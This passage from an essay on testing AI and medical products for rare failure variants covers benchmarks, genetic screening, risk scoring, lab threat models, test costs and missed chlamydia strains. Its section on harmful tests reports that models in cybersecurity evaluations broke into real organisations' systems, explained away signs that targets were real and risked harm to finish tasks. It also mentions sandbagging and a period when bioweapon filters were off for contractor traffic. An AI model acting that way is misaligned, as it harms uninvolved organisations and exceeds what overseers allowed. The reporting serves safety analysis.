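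Single messages remain popular because they are much easier to test. Each message needs only one answer and one label. If the user then replies four times, with five possible replies each time, there are 625 possible conversations. A developer can run only some of them, and will probably begin with the most likely. Simulated users also make models harder to compare, because each conversation develops differently. Two models may get different scores because one faced a more persistent user, so the developer has to run many conversations to make a meaningful comparison.

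### The case for testing common failures

A developer could accept all this and still defend the usual suite, because most users will only encounter the common failures, and working on a strange variant takes time from problems that affect more people. The data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on large software systems seem to support this, because removing the faults that almost never caused an error would hardly change how often the systems failed.

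But those data don't measure how much harm each error does. Consider again the chatbot that gets a child's drug dose wrong in 1 of 20,000 conversations because a parent gave the weight in pounds. Suppose it also recommends slightly too little of a fever medicine in 1 of 200 conversations. The second failure is 100 times as common, so it does more harm in total unless the first is at least 100 times as bad when it happens. If the chatbot reads pounds as kilograms, it more than doubles the dose. With some drugs that could put a child in hospital, and few parents would consider 100 slightly longer fevers equally harmful.

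If the pounds error happened in only 1 of 20 million conversations, it would have to be 100,000 times as bad, and the developer would have a much better case for working on the fever medicine first. Yu and colleagues suggest part of this calculation when they multiply a benchmark's failure rate by how often people make such requests. Whether a rare form of a failure deserves priority then depends on whether severity rises faster than frequency falls, which will vary by failure mode. Wrong doses and encouragement of suicide can be severe enough to make up for being rare, but spelling mistakes can't.

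Total harm also leaves out what happens after release. Users soon report a failure that occurs in 1 of 200 conversations, and the developer can repair it, but the first report of a rare and severe variant may be of a death. Testing for the rare variant before release is therefore more valuable than total harm suggests. Developers still need to test for the common failure before release, because in a service with a million conversations a day it would affect 5,000 on the first day.

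The defence therefore gives developers a good reason to test common forms first, and to run those tests on every new version. How much effort should go to rarer forms depends on the harm each one would do, so developers need tests that record severity. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 174 do not distinguish between levels of severity.

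## How do developers choose which rare variants to test for?

Developers cannot test every rare variant of a failure, so they need a rule for choosing among them. The simplest is to count how often each variant occurs and test those above a cut-off.

### A frequency cut-off for cystic fibrosis

Medical geneticists have used a cut-off like this in screening for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and shortens life. Children develop it if they inherit a faulty copy of the *CFTR* gene from each parent. A person with one faulty copy is a carrier and usually has no symptoms, but when two carriers have a child, there is a one-in-four chance that the child has the disease. Carrier screening warns couples of this risk. The failure mode here is a *CFTR* gene that doesn't work. Hundreds of changes to the gene can cause it, and geneticists also call these changes variants.

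In 2001 the American College of Medical Genetics recommended testing for 25 genetic variants that cause cystic fibrosis. Researchers had already described more than 900 variants, according to *Molecular Diagnosis and Genetic Counseling of Cystic Fibrosis and Related Disorders*, and the college picked those that each made up more than 0.1% of the faulty genes in patients of all ethnic groups combined. In 2004 it cut the list to 23 common variants that researchers had confirmed as causes of the disease, according to *Sequencing as a first-line methodology for cystic fibrosis carrier screening*.

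There were good reasons to keep the list of variants short. Some couples end a pregnancy because of such tests, so a laboratory must not report a harmless variant as a dangerous one, and a variant's effect is easiest to confirm when many patients have it. Each added variant also costs money. Ranking by frequency ignores differences in severity, but this matters less when every variant on the list can lead to the same disease than it would for a product whose failures range from misspelt names to deaths.

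The college applied its cut-off to the country as a whole, so it could exclude a variant that was much more common in one ethnic group. Suppose a group has 2% of a country's faulty *CFTR* genes, and one variant makes up 4% of the faulty genes within that group. Nationally, the variant makes up only 0.08% of faulty genes and misses the 0.1% cut-off, although its share within the group is 40 times that.

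The 23 variants came mainly from patients of Northern European or Ashkenazi Jewish descent, according to *Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening*, a guideline from the US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation. Coverage is worst for people of other ancestries, and ranges from 91% of the faulty genes to 3% depending on the ethnic group. The difference is even larger for couples, who learn the full risk only if the test finds both partners' variants. The test identifies about 83% of at-risk couples when both partners come from a group with 91% coverage, but about 1 in 1,100 when both come from a group with 3% coverage.

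Many programmes that screen newborns for the disease also adopted the list, although it was made for another purpose, or tested for only the most common variant. They used the same test for babies of every ancestry.

The college convened a committee in 2020 to make the list fairer and more sensitive, as Rice reports in CAP Today, and in 2023 it raised the minimum to 100 variants. ASCP's *What Are the Latest CFTR Carrier Screening Recommendations?* (2023) gives the aim as identifying at least 95% of carriers across the United States. This target is better than a cut-off because it measures how many carriers a test finds, but a national figure can still hide poor detection in a small group. If a group has 2% of the carriers, a test could find only 40% of that group's carriers and still reach 95% overall by finding just over 96% of the others.

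Inside Precision Medicine's *ACMG Increases Cystic Fibrosis CFTR Variants from 23 to 100* notes that the new list does not apply to newborn screening, so the foundation's guideline separately advises those programmes to test for more than the old 23 variants. Laboratories could avoid lists by reading the whole gene, but Makhamreh, Soster and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking CF Carrier Screening*, write that this is not yet the standard of care for prenatal carrier testing. Genetic tests for toxic reactions to drugs rely on similar lists.

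### Weighting AI failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose a frequency measure for AI safety benchmarks. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by the prevalence of such requests among real users:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Two of the four published products don't follow from the formula. The table gives the published figures per 100,000 queries, with recalculated products in the last column.

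| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 queries | Unrefused requests, as printed | Unrefused requests, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 120 | 901 |

The printed figure for violence can't be right, because it is larger than the number of requests about violence. The two wrong products each use the other row's prevalence (0.194 × 5,930 is 1,150, and 0.152 × 790 is 120). Correcting them reverses the order of the two largest categories, so that sexual content comes first, about six times as frequent as violence. An appendix to the paper also describes sexual content as more frequent than violence. The broader point still holds, since four similar refusal rates correspond to very different numbers of unrefused requests.

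But a developer who used the last column to decide what to test would put self-harm last. Unrefused requests for sexual content are about 820 times as frequent, so a self-harm failure would have to be about 820 times as harmful for the two categories to do equal damage. The formula has no term for severity, so the developer can't use it to find out whether self-harm failures are that much more harmful.

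Rare variants are also hard to detect from the failure rate of a single category. Suppose 1 in 1,000 self-harm requests takes a form that always gets a dangerous answer. Even if the benchmark included that form in the right proportion, the failure rate for self-harm would rise only from 2.2% to about 2.3%.

Yu and colleagues concede in the appendix that a rare catastrophe may matter more than a frequent minor harm, and they add severity as a third factor. Their example estimates what a chatbot's copyright violations might cost a company with 1,000 daily users. They assume that the model fails on 0.6% of the relevant requests, that such requests make up 1% of about 3.65 million queries a year, that about 1 violation in 500 leads to a lawsuit or payment, and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

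The typical award, however, does not reflect the most expensive cases. Yu and colleagues averaged the awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives a figure near the middle of the distribution. They say they wanted to describe typical conditions rather than rare, catastrophic awards. Awards within two standard deviations of that figure range from about $345 to $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000 a year. Most of the expected loss then comes from a small number of very large awards, so a developer who uses a typical severity can leave out most of the harm.

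### Multiplying scores

Engineers have combined frequency and severity for decades in *failure mode and effects analysis*. They list the ways each part of a product can fail and score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A higher detection score means the problem is harder to detect, with 10 meaning that existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number*, and teams have traditionally worked on the highest numbers first.

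Suppose the maker of the leap-day pump gives the overdose a severity score of 10, an occurrence score of 1 and a detection score of 5. Its risk priority number is 10 × 1 × 5 = 50. The pump also has an alarm that often sounds for no reason, with scores of 4, 6 and 5, so its risk priority number is 120. A team that ranks faults by this number would fix the alarm before the overdose, even though the overdose could kill a patient.

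The arithmetic goes wrong because the scores are only ranks. If a death scores 10 and an annoyance scores 4, multiplying the scores treats the death as two and a half times as bad. Occurrence scores compress frequency in the same way. In the American car industry's 2008 manual, a 6 meant about 1 failure in 500 and a 2 meant no more than 1 in a million, so a difference of at least 2,000 times was scored as a factor of three. Yu and colleagues' benchmark on teenagers' mental health has a milder form of the problem. It gives four levels of severity weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a failure at the top level counts ten times as much as one at the second-lowest, however much worse it really is.

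In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three scores with a table. Teams still give the scores, but they look up the combination in the table to find a high, medium or low *action priority*. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve the design or its checks, or record why the existing ones are good enough. If it is medium, the team should do so, and if it is low, the team may.

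| Failure on the invented pump | Severity × occurrence × detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose, occurrence scored 1 | 10 × 1 × 5 | 50 | Low |
| Overdose, occurrence scored 2 | 10 × 2 × 5 | 100 | Medium |
| Overdose, harder to detect | 10 × 2 × 7 | 140 | High |
| Needless alarm | 4 × 6 × 5 | 120 | Medium |
| Needless alarm, harder to detect | 4 × 6 × 7 | 168 | Medium |

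The new method corrects the ranking when both failures are hard to detect, giving the overdose a high priority and the alarm a medium one even though the alarm's product is larger. But with the original scores of 10, 1 and 5, the overdose still ranks below the alarm, because the handbook reserves an occurrence score of 1 for causes that the design has made impossible and gives them all a low priority. The leap-day error is rare but possible, so the team should have scored it at least 2. A team that uses 1 to mean "we have never seen this" will give a low priority to failures it has had no chance to see.

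The detection score causes a subtler problem because it records how well the team thinks its own checks work, and the team is wrong about that wherever there is a coverage gap. The pump maker tests month ends and year ends, so it might well score detection of calendar errors at 2. The overdose would then have scores of 10, 2 and 2 and a low action priority, so the team would not have to look further.

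### Sorting driving scenarios

A team can score only the failures it has identified. Engineers who build self-driving and driver-assistance systems often can't identify them all, because ordinary traffic can be dangerous even when every component works. For example, a camera might work as designed and still fail to detect a person in a white coat against snow.

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards of this kind, which come from design limits or foreseeable misuse. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups, based on whether engineers know about the scenario and whether the system behaves safely in it.

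| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Keep it safe when the design changes | Change the design or limit its use, then test again |
| Unknown | Nothing to fix, though exploration may reveal it | Search for it before release |

Developers aim to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose engineers know that low sun can blind the camera. They test the car at dawn, find that it brakes late, and add a radar check. The scenario then becomes known and safe. To find unsafe scenarios that nobody has listed, they might drive long distances on varied roads or have a simulator combine weather, road layouts and other traffic at random. When one of these tests reveals an unsafe scenario, they treat it the same way as the low sun.

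Many rare variants of known failures start out in the unknown and unsafe group. For example, engineers may know that a car can fail to detect a pedestrian without knowing that it fails when the pedestrian carries a large umbrella in low sun. Unlike a frequency cut-off or a table of scores, this way of sorting reminds developers to keep looking for unsafe scenarios after every listed one passes.

It doesn't tell the developer where to look, though, and the groups are only as good as the scenario descriptions. If engineers test ten scenarios with a pedestrian at night and record "pedestrian at night" as known and safe, they may stop looking at a group that includes the dangerous case of someone pushing a pram in heavy rain. The pump maker did the same when it treated month ends as representative of every calendar boundary.

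The engineers must also decide when to stop searching. Under ISO 21448, they set a criterion for acceptable risk and a target that would show they have met it, such as a number of hours driven without dangerous behaviour. By the rule of three, after 3,000 such hours they can be about 95% confident only that dangerous behaviour occurs less than once per 1,000 hours on average.

### Threat models at AI companies

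Companies that build the most capable AI models start with how severe the harm could be when they choose tests for their worst risks. They pick a few kinds of catastrophe and write *threat models*, which describe who or what could cause the harm and by what steps.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area qualifies only if it involves a plausible, severe harm that OpenAI can measure, that people couldn't already cause without advanced AI, and that is either immediate or irreversible. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version was still in use on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's model Astra had reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity.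 Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

These criteria keep developers from passing over a rare catastrophe in favor of a frequent nuisance, but they leave other gaps. A chatbot that talks one user into suicide falls far short of the severity they require, so other tests have to catch it. The requirement that a harm be measurable is practical, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model crosses it. But the failures hardest to measure include those that models show only rarely or only outside tests. OpenAI keeps a second list of research areas that don't meet all the criteria, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

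The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for a broader search. This voluntary code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to society, write scenarios for each risk they identify, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Companies decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so they can follow the code and still omit a particular variant.

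OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the same four risks. One of them, harmful manipulation, isn't an area OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, so the failures the company looks for depend partly on which document applies.

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4. The reports cover four threat models: sabotage or other misaligned behaviour by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* calls an attack with a novel weapon highly unlikely but gives it priority because the damage could be enormous and such rare events give little warning. This is a reason not to exclude variants from testing just because they are rare. Cyberattacks are not one of the four threat models, even though they account for more of the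 changes in the latest report than anything else, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also addresses rare variants of misalignment. As part of its argument, the company claims that undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm. It lists as a limitation the possibility that some forms are harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

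Within a threat model, Anthropic chooses among variants mainly by likelihood. In its February report, it assumes that making a known chemical or biological weapon takes months, so a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. Anthropic therefore concentrates on a jailbreak that anyone can find online, that works on every relevant question and that doesn't make the answers worse. Under "other threat variants", the report lists seven more routes that Anthropic considers less likely. An attacker might discover a private jailbreak, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's exemption from the filters, or piece together the answer by asking harmless-looking questions. Two more routes involve stealing the model, and Anthropic has redacted the seventh.

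Ranking routes by likelihood makes sense here, as it does in cystic fibrosis screening, because every route leads to much the same harm. But several unlikely routes can add up. If each of the seven had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 13%. Anthropic explains why it considers each published route unlikely but gives no probabilities, so readers can't calculate the combined risk.

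Anthropic protects its most capable models with classifiers, automatic filters that block help with such weapons, but contractors had another route to that help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes the August report, from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could have stopped the people this threat model describes. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk for that period, though not above "low", according to rud.is.

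None of the routes published in February matches this one, though the redacted route might. Anthropic had thought of the general failure. In a footnote to the same report, it wrote that it expected periods when the filters are down to be rare. It also regularly sent the same test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own systems to check that each blocked the same content. The report's description of those checks doesn't mention the contractors' platforms. Sending the same prompts through those platforms would probably have revealed the gap on the first day.

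## What does it cost to confirm or rule out a suspected variant?

Once someone suspects a particular variant, the developer can weigh the price of a test against the harm it might prevent. The test is worth running if

chance that the variant exists × chance that the test detects it × harm averted > full cost of the test

Suppose a confirmatory test costs $20,000 and has a 90% chance of detecting the variant if it exists, and that detecting it would avert $10 million of harm. If engineers put the chance that the variant exists at 5%, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $450,000, and they should run the test. If they put it at 0.01%, the expected benefit is only $900 and they should not. The test breaks even when that chance is about 0.22%, so engineers who say 5% could be overestimating by a factor of 20 and the test would still pay for itself.

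Testing averts harm only if the developer acts on the result, and what the repair requires must be subtracted from the benefit. Repairs can take processor time as well as money. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket left some number conversions in its guidance software unprotected to keep the processor within a workload limit.

A single pass doesn't rule the variant out either. If the variant initially has a 5% chance of existing, one pass lowers that to about 0.5%. A second test would still have an expected benefit of about $47,000, so it is worth another $20,000, provided it wouldn't miss the variant for the same reasons as the first. After a second pass, the expected benefit of a third test falls below $5,000, and the developer can reasonably stop.

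The rule fails on long lists. Suppose the engineers list 1,000 variants and give each a 0.01% chance of existing. There is almost a 10% chance that at least one is real, but testing them all would cost $20 million for an expected benefit of $900,000. The developer needs a test that costs less than $900 per variant, so cheap checks like Gaikwad's two-hour translation experiment on a laptop are very useful.

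### When most alarms are false

Cheap tests are wrong more often. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it passes. Suppose a developer screens 100,000 suspected variants, of which 0.1% are real, with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The last column applies the decision rule to a $20,000 confirmatory test, using the same invented figures as before.

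| Screening result | Real | Not real | Share that are real | Expected benefit of a confirmatory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | $744,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 0.01% | $910 |
| All suspected variants | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | $9,000 |

Only about 8% of flagged variants are real, because harmless variants are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake outnumber all the real ones. A developer who treated every flag as a fault would make about 11 unnecessary repairs for each useful one. Still, a flag makes a variant about 80 times as likely to be real, which is enough to justify the expensive test.

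If the screening test costs $10 per variant, the two stages together cost about $23 million, compared with $2 billion for running the confirmatory test on every variant. They find 81 of the 100 real variants, because each stage misses some. The two tests also need to fail in different ways. If both check the pump's dates against the same faulty calendar program, the second will repeat the first one's false alarms.

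People can also get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. In some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### What false alarms cost in newborn screening

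Programmes that screen newborns for rare diseases have used two-stage testing for years. *The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing* describes its use in Minnesota for a group of inherited disorders that stop the body from processing certain nutrients. About 1.1% of babies needed a second, more specific laboratory test after an abnormal first result. Only four of the 1,614 abnormal results, about 1 in 400, turned out to be real.

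Without the second test, doctors would have had to call back all 1,614 families. The recommended follow-up for one of the main markers includes eight laboratory tests, with charges of up to $660 per child. Testing all 1,614 children would therefore cost roughly $1.1 million at most, plus at least one doctor's visit each. The paper calls the available data on the cost of false alarms anecdotal. A detailed analysis of Minnesota's savings exists, but the state health department's review board vetoed its publication out of concern that it might violate a state law.

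Families may use more medical care even after follow-up tests come back clear. *The health system impact of false positive newborn screening results* followed children whose screening had wrongly suggested MCADD, a disorder that stops the body from turning some fats into energy. These children saw a doctor about 11 times a year, compared with 8.4 and 9 in two other groups. They averaged 0.15 hospital stays a year, compared with 0.06 and 0.08, but went to emergency departments slightly less often.

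These averages do not adjust for other differences between the children, and the hospital figure is based on only 27 stays. Babies who were already unwell may have been more likely both to get a false alarm and to need a doctor later. Other evidence is mixed. The review *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results* cites one American study that found twice as many hospitalised children after a false alarm and another that found no difference in health care use by six months of age. A third found more urgent outpatient visits, but only among babies born early.

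### What it costs to test an AI model

For AI models, the basic expense is running the model many times. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects published prices. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 runs, which would cost $55,000 at that price. For a failure that occurs once in a million runs, the cost would be about $5.5 million.

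Other published prices per run are similar. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment in which six models attempted 1,800 robot tasks for $4,936, or $2.74 each. Single chatbot answers can be far cheaper. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent each, the three million answers needed to look for a one-in-a-million failure would cost $3,000.

Most benchmarks run each task once, which gives little information about reliability. The Hugging Face article cites a benchmark on which an agent's performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would have raised the cost of the leaderboard to about $320,000.

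Even ordinary comparisons require repeated runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that it took about 21 runs of each version to detect the gain from one model upgrade, and roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to distinguish between similar coding agents. Ten runs cost about $8, so 113 runs of each of two agents would cost less than $200, excluding the cost of auditing the results. However, that many runs is only enough to compare average performance.

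Developers also pay again for each new version. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and one through a related benchmark costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. To save money, *EarlyEval* predicts how a run will end and stops it early. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) instead runs a selected fifth of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the cost for one model from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points.

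Both methods are good for estimating an average, but they can make rare variants harder to find. Dropping the only test of a rare variant hardly changes the average, so the estimate can be accurate even when that test is missing. Stopping a run early misses failures that happen near the end, such as an agent forgetting an instruction late in a long task. *Evaluating More with Less* also found that asking a language model which tasks looked hardest turned up more failures sooner than the selection methods that were best at estimating success rates.

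Someone then has to judge the results. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers and is scored against 8,316 criteria. Running one agent through it costs about $8,000. According to the Hugging Face article, grading costs $66 per paper with a small model and about $830 with a stronger one, so grading all 20 with the stronger model would cost about $16,600, roughly twice as much as the runs. Errors in the test environment also affected roughly 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, so the environment, rather than the model, may have caused a failed run.

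Human experts are slower still. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and takes ten minutes per answer. Grading 30,000 answers would cost $750,000. If an automated grader flags 1% of them and the expert reads only those, the cost drops to $7,500, but the expert won't see any harmful answers that the grader passed. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends validating automated graders against human experts, which requires the experts to also read a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

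Some suspicions can't be settled by running the model alone. To learn whether a chatbot would help a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, a developer might have volunteers do a harmless version of the work and compare those who use the chatbot with those who don't. The Hugging Face article gives no price for a study like this, but one of its examples suggests how much human participants add. One pass through RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, costs $140 to $840 in computing. Its human comparison took 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the experts' time alone could cost up to about $57,000.

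Delaying a release can cost more than the test itself. The $20,000 test discussed earlier has an expected benefit of $450,000, but it is not worth running if it delays the release by a week and the developer permanently loses $1 million in earnings. Often the earnings are only postponed, and the developer can avoid much of the delay by testing earlier or releasing to a few users first. If a developer starts looking for variants only in the last week before launch, almost none will justify a test.

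In April 2026, Anthropic accepted a delay by freezing changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after the problems were fixed. The company has not said how much the freeze cost.

### When the test itself does harm

Tests can also hurt people outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

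In the tests, the models had to break into fictional targets. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open. The models ran without the released versions' safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

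The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August in transcripts it had not originally checked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which an AI model reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and too willing to risk harm to finish a task. It had reported milder forms of both behaviours before, but said the incidents changed its view of how severe their consequences could be. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting signs of whether the systems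 were real and that couldn't be solved using only the permitted targets.

The incidents revealed a gap in test coverage, which took few runs to test once Anthropic had identified it. They accounted for six of the 141,006 original runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, so two runs would have about a 96% chance of showing the problem at least once. Two newer models did so in roughly 30% of runs. The comparison with the original rate is loose because the original runs covered many different models and exercises. Anthropic is also cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

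The decision rule has to include this kind of harm in the cost of testing. If each break-in did $1 million of damage (an invented figure) and 1 run in 23,500 caused one, the expected damage would be about $43 a run. For 30,000 runs, that is $1.3 million, compared with $55,000 to run them at the leaderboard's price. Better isolation would easily be worth paying for.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It has since resumed them under tighter rules. Tests run without internet access by default, the testers check the isolation beforehand, and a monitor can end a run that goes outside its limits. The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and, according to Ryan, temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that give models internet access.

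These restrictions could create new gaps. A model that uses the internet in deployment may fail there in ways that an isolated test can't reveal, and it may recognise a simulated internet as fake. Giving the model real access has its own risks. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against this danger.

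### Who pays, and who bears the harm

So far the rule has included all the harm a test would avert, but a company deciding whether to pay for the test may count only its own losses. In the first example, suppose the company expects lawsuits and lost sales to cost it 2% of the $10 million. At a 5% chance that the variant exists, the test is worth $450,000 to everyone combined but only $9,000 to the company, so the company won't spend $20,000 on it. The test would be worth its price to the company only if it expected to bear at least 4.4% of the harm. Liability law and regulation can raise that share.

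The organisations in Anthropic's incidents had no say in the tests, and they depended on the company to tell them what had happened. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Companies that hire outside testers may not be told about a fault either. According to a commentary in SC Media, testing contracts usually require the tester to report problems found in the customer's own tests, but not a fault in shared equipment found during another customer's tests. The commentary recommends that testers record the exact configuration used in every run, tell every customer whose runs used a faulty one, and trace past runs on request.

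Independent testing could correct for a developer's incentive to skip tests, but few outsiders can afford much of it. One PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500 with grading, and the Hugging Face article estimates that comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the companies building the models still do much of the testing internally.

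The Hugging Face article mainly proposes that groups stop paying for the same runs repeatedly. Companies, academics and auditors often run overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks, then publish little more than a score. If they released the full record of each run in a common format, the next group could spend its money on new variants instead. The first group would still pay the full cost of the original test, though, while its competitors shared the benefit.

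## Where has a variant missing from a test harmed patients?

Medicine has some of the best records of rare variants that tests missed, because health authorities count cases and laboratories keep old samples. A diagnostic test looks for a marker of a disease, such as a stretch of DNA or a protein. If a variant lacks that marker, the result is negative however ill the patient is. This has happened with chlamydia, HIV and malaria, and the genetic tests doctors use to set doses of some cancer drugs have a similar gap.

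### Chlamydia in Sweden

Chlamydia is a sexually transmitted bacterial infection that often causes no symptoms. Without treatment, it can scar a woman's fallopian tubes and cause infertility or an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb. Laboratories test for it by copying one chosen stretch of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to measure, so the test misses any strain that lacks that stretch.

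Roche and Abbott made two of the three tests that Swedish laboratories commonly used. Both tests targeted part of the bacterium's plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from its chromosome. Each bacterium has four to eight copies, according to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*, so there is more DNA to find. But one strain had lost 377 of the roughly 7,500 DNA letters in the ring, including both targets. The third test, from Becton Dickinson, targeted a different part of the ring and detected the strain.

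In 2006, chlamydia cases in Halland County unexpectedly fell by 25%. Two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, ran samples through the usual Abbott test and through a second test that looks for a gene on the chromosome. About 13% of the infections showed up only on the second test.

In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) compared Swedish counties by the test they used. Where laboratories used the Roche or Abbott test, the share of positive results fell from 7.8% in the first half of 2004 to 6.7% in the first half of 2006. Where they used the Becton Dickinson test, it stayed close to 7.8%. Without this comparison, the fall could have been mistaken for a decline in infections.

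The strain had been spreading for years by then. In *The new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis was present as early as 2003*, Jurstrand, Fredlund and Unemo (2013) tested frozen samples from a clinic in Örebro County. None of the 68 infected patients from 2002 had the strain, but one of the 61 from 2003 did. By late 2006 it made up 38% of the county's cases.

Herrmann and colleagues cite a rough estimate that laboratories missed about 8,000 chlamydia infections in 2006. If the share of positive tests in counties using Roche or Abbott tests had stayed at its 2004 level, their laboratories would have found only about 1,700 more infections in the first half of 2006, so the estimate for the year must rest on other assumptions too. According to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, reported cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, after laboratories changed their tests. Part of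 the increase came from finding infections that had been missed earlier, but chlamydia was also becoming more common.

It is much less clear how many people the missed infections injured. Herrmann and colleagues write that the infections led to ectopic pregnancies and infertility, but they give no count and call for research into whether these complications were more common where the tests had failed. *Chlamydia trachomatis and the Risk of Pelvic Inflammatory Disease*, a study of primary care patients, suggests why a count would be difficult. Women who had tested positive had 1.2 ectopic pregnancies per 1,000 women a year, compared with 0.4 among those who had tested negative. If half of the 8,000 missed infections were in women, that difference would mean about three extra ectopic pregnancies a year. Untreated women probably fare worse than the women who had tested positive, most of whom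 presumably got antibiotics, but even several times that number could go unnoticed in national statistics.

Abbott released a redesigned test with a second target in January 2008, and Roche did the same in June. Some laboratories kept using the old kits. In Belgian quality checks between 2008 and 2012, laboratories gave the correct result for samples of the Swedish strain in only 307 of 401 attempts, according to *External Quality Assessment for the Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis in Urine*.

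In 2019, Finnish laboratories found a chlamydia strain that the Aptima Combo 2 test missed. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* identifies a single changed DNA letter in the test's target as the likely cause. The strain soon turned up across Norway. *The 'Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis' escaping detection* reports it in 81 of 97 Norwegian samples on which two tests had disagreed.

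### HIV-1 group O

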